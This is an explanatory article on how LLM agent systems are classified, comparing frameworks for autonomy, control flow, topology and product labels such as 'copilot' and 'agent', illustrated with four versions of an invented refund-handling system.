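# Taxonomies of control, autonomy and structure in LLM agent systems

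## What an LLM agent system is made of and what can vary

An LLM agent system is software in which one or more large language models (LLMs) carry out a task, usually with access to other programs. An LLM is a neural network that produces text in response to text; ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Other software in the system reads the model's output and acts on it, by searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying out money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use such systems to process documents, answer customers and write code.

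In some LLM agent systems, the model only fills in two or three blanks in a script. In others, it makes and follows its own plan and starts further agents along the way. Vendors and researchers call both "agents", and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word still has no standard definition. Taxonomies of agent systems are meant to be more exact. They name the ways in which designs vary and classify each system by them. Developers choosing a design, companies buying a system and regulators writing rules can all use this detail, provided it is worth the effort of collecting.

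### Model calls, prompts and tools

The smallest part of an agent system is a single model call, in which the software sends the model some text, called the prompt, and gets text back. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour, context such as the conversation so far, and the task. For a shop that handles refunds, these might be the refund policy, the customer's earlier messages and today's complaint.

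A model call yields text and nothing more. To look up an order or move money, the system needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that the surrounding software runs when the model requests it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about the division of labour: the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the exchange in five steps, which look like this for a refund:

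1. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. One might be `look_up_order`, which takes an order number.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs: `look_up_order`, order 4417.
3. The application runs the query against the shop's database.
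4. The application sends a second request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the result.
5. The model answers in words, or asks for another tool.

The model receives only a description of each tool. The surrounding software keeps the tool's code and any password the code needs. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model vendor's servers instead of the developer's, but the model still only makes the request.

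Every action passes through ordinary software, so the developer can make many choices in advance. By default, the model determines whether to call a tool and how many to call, but OpenAI also lets developers force a call to a particular tool. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply inputs that the application already has. For example, if the application already has the order number for a refund, the code can pass it to the refund tool directly, so the model can't get it wrong.

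After the model requests an action, a person can also decide whether the software carries it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. When the model requests a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of running the tool. Once a person approves or rejects the request, possibly much later, the same run continues from where it paused.

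In an agent loop, the application repeats the exchange until the model stops calling tools. Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as planning, acting and observing, and call the software that drives it the harness. A developer can cap the number of rounds. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a loop without limits runs until the model finishes on its own. The kit's cap on turns also counts the final answer, so ten rounds of tool calls need a cap of eleven.

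### Five common arrangements

Vendors' guides and academic surveys describe many ways of combining model calls, under varying names. Five of them recur.

In a fixed chain, the developer sets the order of the model calls, and the output of each call goes into the prompt of the next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* suggests adding checks in ordinary code between the calls to catch a task that has gone off course.

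A router with specialised workers starts with one call that classifies the input and sends it to the worker responsible for that class. Customer service is a standard case, where refund requests go to one worker and technical questions to another. The router picks from branches that the developer has written beforehand.

A single agent loop has one model and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as single-agent as long as one model instance controls this sequence, even if the model also reviews its own work.

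In an orchestrator-subagent system, a central agent divides the task and hands the parts to other agents, which may work in parallel. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* calls this the manager pattern, in which the manager uses tool calls to reach its subagents, just as it would to query a database.

Without a central agent, peers pass work or messages directly to one another. In the version OpenAI describes, one agent hands the conversation over to another. Weber mentions other ways to coordinate, including votes, auctions and a shared "blackboard" where agents post their results.

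Weber reports that orchestrators and routers were the most frequent designs among published case studies of multi-agent systems on one development platform in 2025. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding assistants, which start worker agents to handle parts of a programming job.

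How a system's parts are connected does not determine how it behaves. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) sorts multi-agent systems by shape into chains, stars with a central coordinator, and meshes. A router and an orchestrator both form a star, so their diagrams could look identical. But the router can only send work down paths that a developer laid out, while the orchestrator creates new subtasks for each input.

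### Four questions

It therefore helps to put four questions to any LLM agent system separately.

Who chooses the next step? It may be the developer's code, a model or a person.

Systems also vary in how fixed the path is, which is a separate question from whether a model makes the choices. In a router, for example, a model chooses, but only between a few paths written in advance. Such mixtures are common. Arunkumar and colleagues see a shift in engineering practice towards designs in which developers specify the permitted transitions and models make local decisions. These systems do not fit neatly into a two-way division like Anthropic's, between "workflows" on predefined paths and "agents" that direct themselves.

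How are the agents connected? The answer is the system's topology, meaning which agents can instruct or message which others.

Agent systems vary in when people can intervene. A person can approve an action before it happens, correct the agent or give it new instructions while it works, or stop it at any time. OpenAI's software handles approvals the same way whether a tool belongs to a lone agent or to one nested inside another, so an observer can infer little about oversight from the topology.

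### A refund system in four versions

In an invented example, an online shop builds software to handle messages from customers who want refunds. Refunds are a useful case because one OpenAI guide recommends refund approval as a job for agents but also lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight.

Version 1 is a fixed chain with no human involved. One model call extracts the order number and the complaint from the message, and code fetches the order. A second call judges whether the case meets the shop's policy, and code pays if the answer is yes. A third call writes the reply.

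In Version 2, a model reads the message and picks one of three scripted branches: lost parcel, damaged goods or cancelled order. The script then prepares the refund, and a clerk approves each payment. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a similar template that checks a mailbox every 15 minutes, has a model sort new messages into categories such as inquiries and billing, writes a reply from a prompt specific to the category, and saves it as a draft instead of sending it.

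Version 3 is one model in a loop of at most ten steps. Its eight tools let it look up an order, read the customer's history, track a parcel, search the refund policy, open a photograph, write to the customer, pay a refund and close the case. The model chooses the order in which it uses them, but a clerk approves every tool call, including the harmless ones.

Version 4 has a lead agent that creates subagents at run time. For a simple complaint it may create none, and for a suspicious one it may create several to examine the parcel, the photographs and the customer's past claims. The agents share the same eight tools. The clerk can only read a log and stop the system.

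| Version | Who chooses the next step | How fixed the path is | How agents are connected | Where the clerk can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's code | Written in advance | Model calls in a row | Nowhere |
| 2 | A model picks the branch, code does the rest | Three written branches | A router with three branches | Before each payment |
| 3 | The model | Open, up to ten steps | One agent alone | Before every tool call |
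| 4 | The lead agent and its subagents | Open, including the number of agents | An orchestrator with subagents | At any time, but only to stop |

### Two meanings of autonomy

Two careful readers of the literature could rank these versions by autonomy very differently, because the word has two common meanings.

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023), a taxonomy of multi-agent systems, describes high autonomy as independence from the rules and mechanisms set by a system's architect. Händler says explicitly that it does not mean independence from user intervention. Weber uses the word in much the same way, for the degree of control left to a model. Autonomy in this sense is independence from the designer, or how far the system decides at run time what its developer could have fixed in advance. Version 1 has very little of it, while Version 3 has a lot because the model selects every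 step.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It points out that a capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, as Version 3 must. Version 1 is independent of its user in this sense, because it pays refunds overnight with no one present.

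From least to most autonomous, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4 if autonomy means independence from the designer, and 3, 2, 4, 1 if it means independence from the user. Version 4 ranks just below Version 1 in the second order because a clerk can stop it. Both orders are inferred from the published definitions, since the system is invented and nobody has classified it. The second also assumes that the shop is the user and the clerk acts for it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, who could arguably be the customer.

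Experiments have adopted the user meaning of autonomy too. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that wrote messages on a participant's behalf. Under "No Autonomy", the agent composed each message but needed the participant's approval or edits before sending it. Under "Full Autonomy", it sent messages automatically, and participants could only watch. The agent composed the messages in both conditions, so the two would be close together under Händler's definition.

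Some definitions combine different meanings of autonomy. Reid and colleagues, for example, define it as the degree to which an agent can "decide on and execute actions independently". This definition gives no way to tell whether Version 3, which decides freely but cannot execute alone, is more autonomous than Version 1, which executes alone but decides almost nothing.

Action scope is what a system can affect through its tools and permissions, and neither meaning covers it. Feng and colleagues discuss it under the term "agency". In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, with high autonomy and low agency. Likewise, if the shop took the payment tool away from Version 3, the system's action scope would shrink, but the model would still choose every step and the clerk would still approve each one.

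### Labels, level scales and profiles

Frameworks describe such differences in three formats. A label, such as "agent" or "copilot", puts a system in a category. A level scale ranks systems in steps along one dimension. Feng and colleagues' scale, for instance, has five levels, from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. A profile gives a system a separate value on each of several dimensions, as the table of refund systems does informally. The formats can also be combined, as in Händler's profile, which rates each of 12 aspects of a system's architecture on a three-step scale of autonomy.

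On a level scale, any two systems either tie or one ranks above the other. With profiles, system A ranks above system B only if A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If the first value is independence from the designer and the second is independence from the user, Version 1 is (low, high) and Version 3 is (high, low), so neither ranks above the other. Version 4 is high on both, so it ranks above Version 3. A single autonomy score would either rank one of Versions 1 and 3 above the other or make them equal, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which of them has the clerk.

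A profile takes more work to fill in than a single number, and a regulator would find it harder to turn into a threshold. It is worth the effort only if the dimensions vary separately in practice. If loosely scripted systems were always lightly supervised, a single number would be enough. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that the dimensions do vary separately. They analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users build automations by connecting blocks on a screen. Planning or agentic execution was the model's main task in about 17% of them, compared with 31% for plain text generation, and models were commonly part of a larger structure of control logic and external services. Human approval gates were nevertheless relatively uncommon, so designs like Version 1, with a fixed path and no human supervision, are probably common. But templates only show how a system was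 designed, and a company that downloads one may add human approval before using it. There is weaker evidence for the opposite combination, Version 3, because OpenAI's approval mechanism makes such a system easy to build but doesn't show how many developers build one.

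## What product labels reveal in a survey of 22 systems

Vendors put labels such as "copilot" and "agent" in product names, so buyers see them well before any technical documentation. A label helps buyers only if vendors use it for systems that share a structure. Doubts that "agent" is used this consistently predate LLMs.

### The dispute over "agent"

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) warned in *Intelligent agents* that "agent" might become a "noise" term, misused until it confused researchers themselves, but they conceded that disagreement over its meaning hardly mattered if people were building useful applications. Their weak notion of an agent was a system, usually software, that operated without direct human intervention, communicated with other agents, responded to its surroundings and took the initiative in pursuing goals. A stronger notion, common among AI researchers, added beliefs,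 intentions and other concepts that people normally apply to each other. Even the weak notion combined the two meanings of autonomy, since an agent had to work without intervention and also have some control over its own actions.

Thirty years later, Bent (2025) argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word had lost its usefulness. Bent's examples include two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. One describes a hierarchy of LLMs that makes medical decisions, and the other describes software that learns to play hide and seek by trial and error.

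Companies also disagree about what an agent is. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses an LLM to decide an application's control flow. OpenAI's short definition, which Lassiter and Bent quote, is about delegation: agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Version 2 of the refund system is an agent by LangChain's definition, because a model picks the branch, but hardly by OpenAI's, because a clerk must approve every payment. Roughly the reverse is true of Version 1, which pays refunds on its own but follows steps that its developer wrote.

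Bent wants to repair the word, not drop it. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- It changes its environment in a lasting and measurable way. A basic chatbot, which only returns text, does not.
- It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and it adapts those goals to circumstances.
- It keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

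A system that passes then gets a grade on each of five dimensions. Bent explains the grades largely through examples, many of which have nothing to do with LLMs:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robot arm picks parts from known places | A delivery robot steers around obstacles | A household robot cooks, choosing its own utensils |
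| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system reorganises shelves as inventory changes | A project assistant balances deadlines against workload | A teaching system sets and revises its own objectives for a student |
| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent settings | A personal assistant remembers preferences across conversations | A research system draws on experiments that failed months ago |
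| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier improves through periodic retraining | A quality-control system adapts to new product variants | A traffic system carries strategies from one district to another |
| Autonomy | A trading system halts on known errors | A drone reroutes around unexpected obstacles | A factory controller devises responses to new failures |

Bent's profile grades systems on several dimensions, so it shows differences that the word "agent" alone does not. Bent grades a robot vacuum cleaner as threshold on environmental interaction and goals, and an LLM personal assistant as intermediate on both. Both systems are graded intermediate on autonomy, although the robot cleans without asking anyone and the assistant needs its user to confirm significant decisions. The autonomy grade covers both freedom from supervision and skill in recovering from errors, so strength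 in one can offset weakness in the other.

The three requirements also don't fully match the examples. Bent excludes static expert systems, which apply predefined rules, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and Bent counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience either.

In the refund example, the requirements seem to exclude Versions 1 and 2, whose steps the developer planned, and to include Versions 3 and 4. This depends, however, on whether the shop's customer records count as the system's own lasting representation of its environment. Bent accepts that such implementation details can cause two similar designs to be classified differently.

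Bent anticipated the objection that a strict definition might exclude valuable research, and replied that graded dimensions allow for variety. A more practical problem was that the grades weren't based on measurements, but Lassiter and Bent have since collected metrics for each dimension. One metric, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. A metric like this measures skill, so Version 3 could get a perfect score with or without its clerk.

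### Two meanings of "agentic AI"

Weber notes that some authors use "agentic AI" as an umbrella term that includes single agents, while others use it only for multi-agent systems.

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, argue for the narrower use. In their scheme, an "AI agent" is a single system that uses tools for a specific task, and "agentic AI" is a group of specialised agents that divide up a goal, communicate and share memory. They compare a smart thermostat, which keeps one house at one temperature, with a smart home in which several agents cooperate. For example, a weather agent might forecast a heatwave, and an energy agent would then use solar power to cool the house before electricity prices peak.

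Sapkota and colleagues tie other properties to the number of agents. One of their tables gives AI agents a single-step planning horizon and agentic AI a multi-step one. But their own prominent example of an AI agent, Anthropic's computer-use system, is a single model in a loop that can open a code editor, run commands and debug the result, so one agent can evidently carry out a multi-step plan.

Later work has still adopted the narrow definition. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) cites Sapkota and colleagues when it describes agentic systems as complex multi-agent systems. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), similar definitions appear in a European Commission report and in guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. *Mind The Gap* calls this a "categorical architectural error". Its counterexample is a single LLM in a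 loop that can run code and write to a live database, which may affect the world far more than several models that only exchange messages and have no tools.

"Error" is a strong word for a choice of definition, but the choice can affect which systems a regulation covers. Rules written for agentic AI in the narrow sense would cover Version 4 of the refund system but not Version 3, although both have the same payment tool. Version 3 would still not be covered if the shop removed its clerk.

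Academic writing on governance has not settled how to define agentic AI. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) review 21 papers and share Bent's concern that a poor definition could mislead policymakers. They first define agentic AI as an autonomous system that needs little or no human oversight, and later add interaction among multiple agents.

### Weber's seven forms

In October 2026, Weber examined whether such labels correspond to real structures or are only branding. The survey covers 22 systems, using vendors' documentation and research publications as sources. To avoid the dispute over the word "agent", Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. This broad definition leaves four structural dimensions to distinguish the systems: the architecture, the point at which the user intervenes, the number of agent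 calls a task needs, and the use of tools.

Weber describes six recurring forms in full and a seventh, agentic retrieval, in part. In different words, the summary looks like this:

| Form | Architecture | What the user checks | Agent calls per task | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | One general-purpose agent | Every answer | One | A few |
| Custom agent | One agent with a narrow job | Every answer | One | One at most |
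| Retrieval-augmented generation | One agent with a narrow job | Every answer | One | None |
| Agentic retrieval | Left open | Every answer | Left open | Search and database tools |
| AI-enhanced workflow | A process with a written sequence | Checkpoints, if there are any | Fixed by the process | Fixed by the process |
| Copilot | A router with specialised workers | The result of each action | Two | Functions of a host application |
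| Coding agent | An agent loop | The final result only | Open, with no upper limit | Many |

In retrieval-augmented generation, ordinary software searches a document collection for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model only writes the answer, so the table shows no tools. In agentic retrieval, the model decides what to search for. Published designs range from single loops to hierarchies of agents, and Weber did not study them closely enough to fill in the whole row.

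Who sets the number of calls indicates how fixed a system's path is. A copilot needs two calls, one for the router and one for the worker. A workflow may need more, but its developer knows how many. In a coding agent, the model determines the number by continuing until it judges the task complete. A system that makes fewer calls can still have a less fixed path. In the refund system, Version 1 always makes three calls along a fixed path, while Version 2, where a model chooses the path, may make only one.

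Three of the systems match none of the forms and have their own rows. One is Anthropic's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search, sends out subagents and decides from their findings whether to send more. The technical terms that were supposed to replace marketing terms still leave room for disagreement about this design. Anthropic's engineers call it an orchestrator with workers, while Weber places it closer to a "planner-executor" design because the lead agent revises its plan as results come in.

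The survey tests some labels more thoroughly than others. Weber coined "AI-enhanced workflow" because vendors have no common name for the form. Weber took the description of retrieval-augmented generation from the paper that introduced it and did not check whether products sold under that name fit the description. The claim that labels convey information about architecture therefore rests mainly on copilots and on coding agents, where four major providers use the same kind of loop with subagents.

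### Nine copilots

Weber concludes that "copilot" refers to one architecture. The user states a goal, usually in a chat window. A router identifies the intent, and a specialised worker carries it out in an application such as a spreadsheet. The user sees the effect at once and can keep or change it.

A table in the survey records how well the sources support this picture for nine systems with the label, six of them commercial and three research prototypes. Its entries add up as follows:

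| Property | Source states it | Weber inferred it | Source does not state it | Source states otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A router with workers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| User confirms actions or can undo them | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools operate a host application | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each worker has one narrow function | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The sources state the router-worker structure for only four of the nine: SAP's Joule, Salesforce's Einstein Copilot, Siemens's industrial copilots and a research prototype for selecting manufacturing equipment. For Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, Weber inferred it by inspecting the products or from an interview study with engineers who build copilots. The sources do not state it for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Copilot or for a prototype that configures products. This last prototype supports only one kind of request, so by Weber's account it does not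 need a router. An agricultural prototype has a central controller that selects and coordinates several processing steps, which makes it more of an orchestrator.

Only SAP's Joule has a source for all four properties. The evidence is much better for the weaker claim that a copilot operates an existing application. A buyer can more safely infer from the name where the system works than how it works inside.

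The commercial products look more alike than the prototypes. No vendor's source contradicts the router-worker structure, and both systems that give the user no control over individual actions come from research groups. This supports Weber's view that vendors use the term more consistently than researchers do. But Weber chose systems that already had the label, so the survey cannot show how many router-worker systems go by other names. Version 2 of the refund system has a similar structure, and a shop might well call it an agent.

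### From "copilot" to "agent"

Several of the same vendors have since begun to sell "agents". SAP announced a move from "just AI copilot" to "AI orchestrator", Siemens said something similar, and Salesforce advertised "dynamic multi-step plans". Weber finds that the design changed along with the name. In a copilot, a model selects a single step and the user confirms it, whereas in an agent, the model plans and carries out several steps and the user sees only the outcome.

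In the refund system, both kinds of autonomy rise together. The model makes choices the developer used to make, and the clerk can no longer catch a mistake before money leaves the account. If vendors kept to this usage, a change of name on a product page would be a useful warning.

The evidence for it is a handful of vendors' announcements, which describe what a company wants customers to notice. GitHub has also added an agent mode to GitHub Copilot without renaming the product. A customer who had learned that copilots ask before each step could not tell from the name that this one can now do more.

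Weber acknowledges the survey's limits. One person classified all the systems, with no second coder to check the results, and had to rely solely on vendors' claims for some commercial products. The sample is illustrative, so it cannot show how common each form is. Products also changed during the survey, and some copilots gained abilities that vendors now market as agents.

### Systems inside systems

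The equipment-selection copilot is hard to classify because it looks to its user like a router with workers, but one of the workers is itself a chain of model calls. Siemens's copilots similarly pass tasks to agents that make their own plans. Weber expects more of this nesting and proposes classifying each system at the level the user sees and recording the inner structure as a property of the workers.

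Weber's rule keeps the categories stable. Suppose the shop replaced the damaged-goods branch of Version 2 with Version 4, so that a lead agent and its subagents investigated each complaint before the clerk approved the payment. The system would still be a router under the rule, and the clerk's job would look the same. But the number of model calls would be open-ended, and a buyer who read only the top-level category would not know that.

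Someone also has to decide whether the user is the customer or the clerk. In all four versions, the customer sends a message and gets a reply, so only the clerk sees a difference between them.

### Thirty products in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more detail beyond product names, with 45 fields of information on each of 30 products. This latest edition of the index describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers selected them from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, suit general tasks, choose its own tools, have write access to a computer, and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. These criteria exclude single-purpose and in-house software, including all four refund systems.

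The AI Agent Index contains 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Its home page lists Microsoft's Copilot Agents, Salesforce's Agentforce and SAP's Joule Agents, which supports Weber's account of the relabelling.

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, where level 5 is the most autonomous. Seven of the researchers assigned the levels and filled in the other fields from documentation, demonstrations and other public material, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. The team looked at product interfaces where they could but did not test how the agents behaved. For platforms where customers build agents, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. Under Weber's rule, they would classify what the user sees, so the two methods could describe the same platform quite differently.

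Most products received a range of levels. Chat assistants are generally at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents are at level 4 or 5. Enterprise platforms that use AI to help customers design agents are at level 1 or 2 during design, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spans levels 1 to 4. It resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode, and it can take many steps alone with automatic approval on. Staufer and colleagues also report that it needs the user's permission to edit files and run commands, unless the user has changed the settings. This is hard to reconcile with Weber's table, in which users of coding agents see only the final result. The discrepancy probably arises because no single entry can describe a product whose users set their own level of supervision, though the product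 may have changed between the two studies.

Two products with the same label can also differ in ways that matter to a customer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, goes ahead without asking once it has its instructions.

Developers leave much of the rest undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 products, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Evaluations of the underlying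 model alone do not count, because tools and permissions affect what an agent can do.

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, and a company may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

### What a label is good for

Judging by the published descriptions, some versions of the refund system fit Weber's forms better than others. Version 1 is an AI-enhanced workflow without checkpoints. Version 2 is also a workflow, because its script runs whenever a message arrives, but its router and approvals are typical of a copilot. Version 4 is closest to Anthropic's Research feature, for which Weber has no separate form.

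Neither "coding agent" nor "copilot" fits Version 3, which has a coding agent's loop and a stricter form of a copilot's supervision. A vendor would probably sell it as an agent, and a buyer who relied on Weber's finding would then expect to see only outcomes. Weber's four dimensions do describe it: an agent loop, a check on every action, an open but limited number of calls, and eight tools. If the shop removed the clerk, the label would stay the same even though one of those values would change.

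Labels are still useful, because profiles take much more work to produce. It took seven experts to describe 30 products for the index, and a small shop comparing refund software cannot produce profiles like these. A label can narrow the search and give newcomers a first idea of how a system works, which is the main use Weber intends for the seven forms. Wooldridge and Jennings's concession still holds for people who are building a system, since they know what is in it whatever they call it. It is much less reassuring to buyers, who may have little information besides the label.

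Some of the missing detail is easy to find. The developers of 20 of the 30 products in the index document a way to pause or stop the agent, so a buyer can often check this in an afternoon. The developers of four others, including IBM's watsonx and the workflow platform n8n, document no stop option even though their agents run on their own, so the buyer has to ask them.

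## Anthropic's division between workflows and agents

In December 2024, Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang that drew on the company's work with dozens of teams. Some customers used "agent" for fully autonomous systems, and others used it for scripted ones. The guide calls all of them agentic systems and divides them into workflows, in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

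The division has spread beyond Anthropic. The documentation for Spring AI, a toolkit for Java developers, takes its pattern descriptions and diagrams from Anthropic. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on steering coding agents, adopts the same distinction between workflows and agents.

### Five workflow patterns and an agent pattern

Both classes start from what the guide calls an augmented LLM, a model that can retrieve information, use tools and keep a memory. The guide describes five workflow patterns and one agent pattern. The two middle columns below are a reading of its descriptions:

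| Pattern | What the code fixes | What a model decides | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | The steps and their order | The content of each step | Write marketing copy, then translate it |
| Routing | The branches | Which branch to take | Send easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Parallelisation | The subtasks, or the number of attempts | The content of each answer | Several prompts look for flaws in the same code |
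| Orchestrator-workers | The cycle of dividing, delegating and combining | What the subtasks are | Change several files in a program |
| Evaluator-optimiser | The alternation of writer and critic | The feedback, and sometimes whether to continue | Polish a literary translation |
| Agent | The tools and any limit on steps | Every next step, and when to finish | Resolve a reported software fault |

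Parallelisation comes in two forms, sectioning and voting. In sectioning, separate model calls handle independent subtasks. For example, one call might answer a customer while another screens the customer's message for inappropriate content. In voting, several calls attempt the same task and ordinary code combines the results. The developer can set how many flags are needed to block a post, such as two from five calls.

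The evaluator-optimiser pattern suits tasks with clear evaluation criteria, where a person's comments would visibly improve a draft and a model can supply similar comments. The agent pattern is the agent loop, which begins with a command from the user or a discussion with them. The agent may pause for a person's judgement.

### The line that picks the next step

Version 1 of the refund system is a chain. In simplified code, it looks like this:

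```
facts   = model("Extract order number and complaint", message)
order   = look_up_order(facts.order_number)
verdict = model("Does this case meet the policy?", facts, order)
if verdict == "yes": pay_refund(order)
reply   = model("Write the reply", verdict)

# The developer's ordering of these lines picks every next step
```

Version 2 is a router:

```
branch = model("Lost, damaged or cancelled?", message)   # <-- model picks here, once

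if branch == "lost":      run_lost_parcel_script()
if branch == "damaged":   run_damaged_goods_script()
if branch == "cancelled": run_cancelled_order_script()
```

In Version 3, the line that picks the next step sits inside a loop:

```
history = [message]
repeat at most 10 times:
    action = model("Pick a tool or finish", history)     # <-- model picks here, every round
    if action == finish: stop
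    if clerk_approves(action): result = run(action)
    else:                      result = "rejected"
    history = history + [action, result]
```

The model picks the next step, even though the clerk is part of the loop. If the clerk rejects something, the rejection goes into the history and the model chooses again.

Version 1 is a chain, but the model's verdict determines whether the code pays, so one line works like a router with two branches. The system is still a workflow under Anthropic's definition, because the developer wrote both outcomes. It is harder to classify under definitions that depend on a model's influence over the program.

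### From two classes to a scale

LangChain defines an agent by control flow, meaning the order of a program's steps and what determines that order, but admits in an early post, *What is an agent?*, that this definition is imperfect. A model that routes between two paths qualifies, although few people would call it an agent. The post therefore treats "agentic" as a matter of degree, with a system becoming more agentic as a model decides more of what it does.

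The company's current version is by Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, and keeps the definition but sets out six levels: hand-written code, a single model call, a chain, a router, a state machine and an autonomous agent. A system's level depends on who makes three decisions:

- what each step outputs
- which step comes next
- which steps are available at all

A state machine is a program that moves between defined stages and may return to earlier ones. In the early post, a system reaches this level when a model also decides whether to continue or finish. Systems at the highest level build their own tools and reuse them. Both posts give the example of Voyager, an agent that learned skills in the game Minecraft and stored them for later.

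Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open AI software, rates "agency" from zero to three stars in *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for its smolagents library. Agency here means the influence of a model's output on the program, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for action scope. A model gets no stars if its output doesn't change the program's course, one if it acts as a router, and two if it selects a tool or controls a loop. A system gets three if one agentic workflow can start another, or if the model acts by writing code and can define its own tools.

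The star ratings have changed over time. The blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…* quotes an earlier table that gave three stars to a model controlling a loop and had no row for agents that write code. Version 3 would have one star fewer in the later table, even with the same software.

The four refund systems seem to fit the three schemes as follows:

| Version | Workflow or agent | Control-flow level | Stars |
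|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workflow | Chain, or router if the policy check counts | None, or one |
| 2 | Workflow | Router | One |
| 3 | Agent | State machine | Two |
| 4 | Either | State machine or higher | Three |

The schemes use the same order but differ on where agents begin. Ou writes that an agent starts when the model chooses the next step, so Version 2 is already an agent, but under Anthropic's division it is still a workflow.

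A scale avoids arguments about borderline systems, but it can hide what raised a score. In the Hugging Face table, a single yes-or-no choice gets three stars if "yes" starts another agentic workflow, while Version 3, which makes up to ten open choices, gets two stars. The third star partly reflects the number of connected workflows, which is a matter of topology.

### Who chooses, and among how many paths

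Anthropic's definitions of workflows and agents combine who chooses the next step with how many sequences of steps are possible. In a router, a model chooses the next step but has only a few paths to choose from. Ordinary code can also choose among many possible paths.

Ordinary code can have many possible paths without a model choosing any of them. A script that runs or skips each of 20 checks depending on the order data has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible paths.

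For the refund systems, the paths are easy to count. Version 1 has one, if the conditional payment counts as part of the policy step. Version 2 has three. In Version 3, the model can pick any of eight tools at each step, so there are 8 possible sequences of one call, 8² of two calls, and so on up to ten:

8 + 8² + 8³ + … + 8¹⁰ = (8¹¹ − 8) / 7 = 1,227,133,512

Seven eighths of these sequences use all ten steps. Version 4 has no comparable figure unless the shop limits both the number of subagents and the steps each may take.

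The count measures how hard a system is to test exhaustively. A tester can run every path in Versions 1 and 2 but can only sample those in Version 3. The count is a poor measure of risk, however. If the shop removed the payment tool, 329,554,456 sequences would remain, but none could pay a refund, while the single path in Version 1 can pay a fraudulent claim every night. The count also excludes the inputs to each tool, so refunds of €20 and €2,000 count as the same, and it excludes the clerk, who can block any harmful call.

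The count also doesn't measure quality. A sensible investigation counts the same as closing one case ten times, which a competent model would never do. The count depends, too, on how the developer packages the tools. If the shop merged the tools for orders, customer history and parcel tracking into one, the number of sequences would fall to 72,559,410, although the system could still find out and do exactly the same things.

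### Cases that the two classes do not settle

The orchestrator pattern is the clearest difficulty, because it comes from the guide itself. Anthropic lists it as a workflow but explains that the central model sets the subtasks for each input. The outer cycle of dividing, delegating and combining is fixed, but so is the outer cycle of an agent loop. If a fixed cycle were enough to make a system a workflow, Version 3 would be one too.

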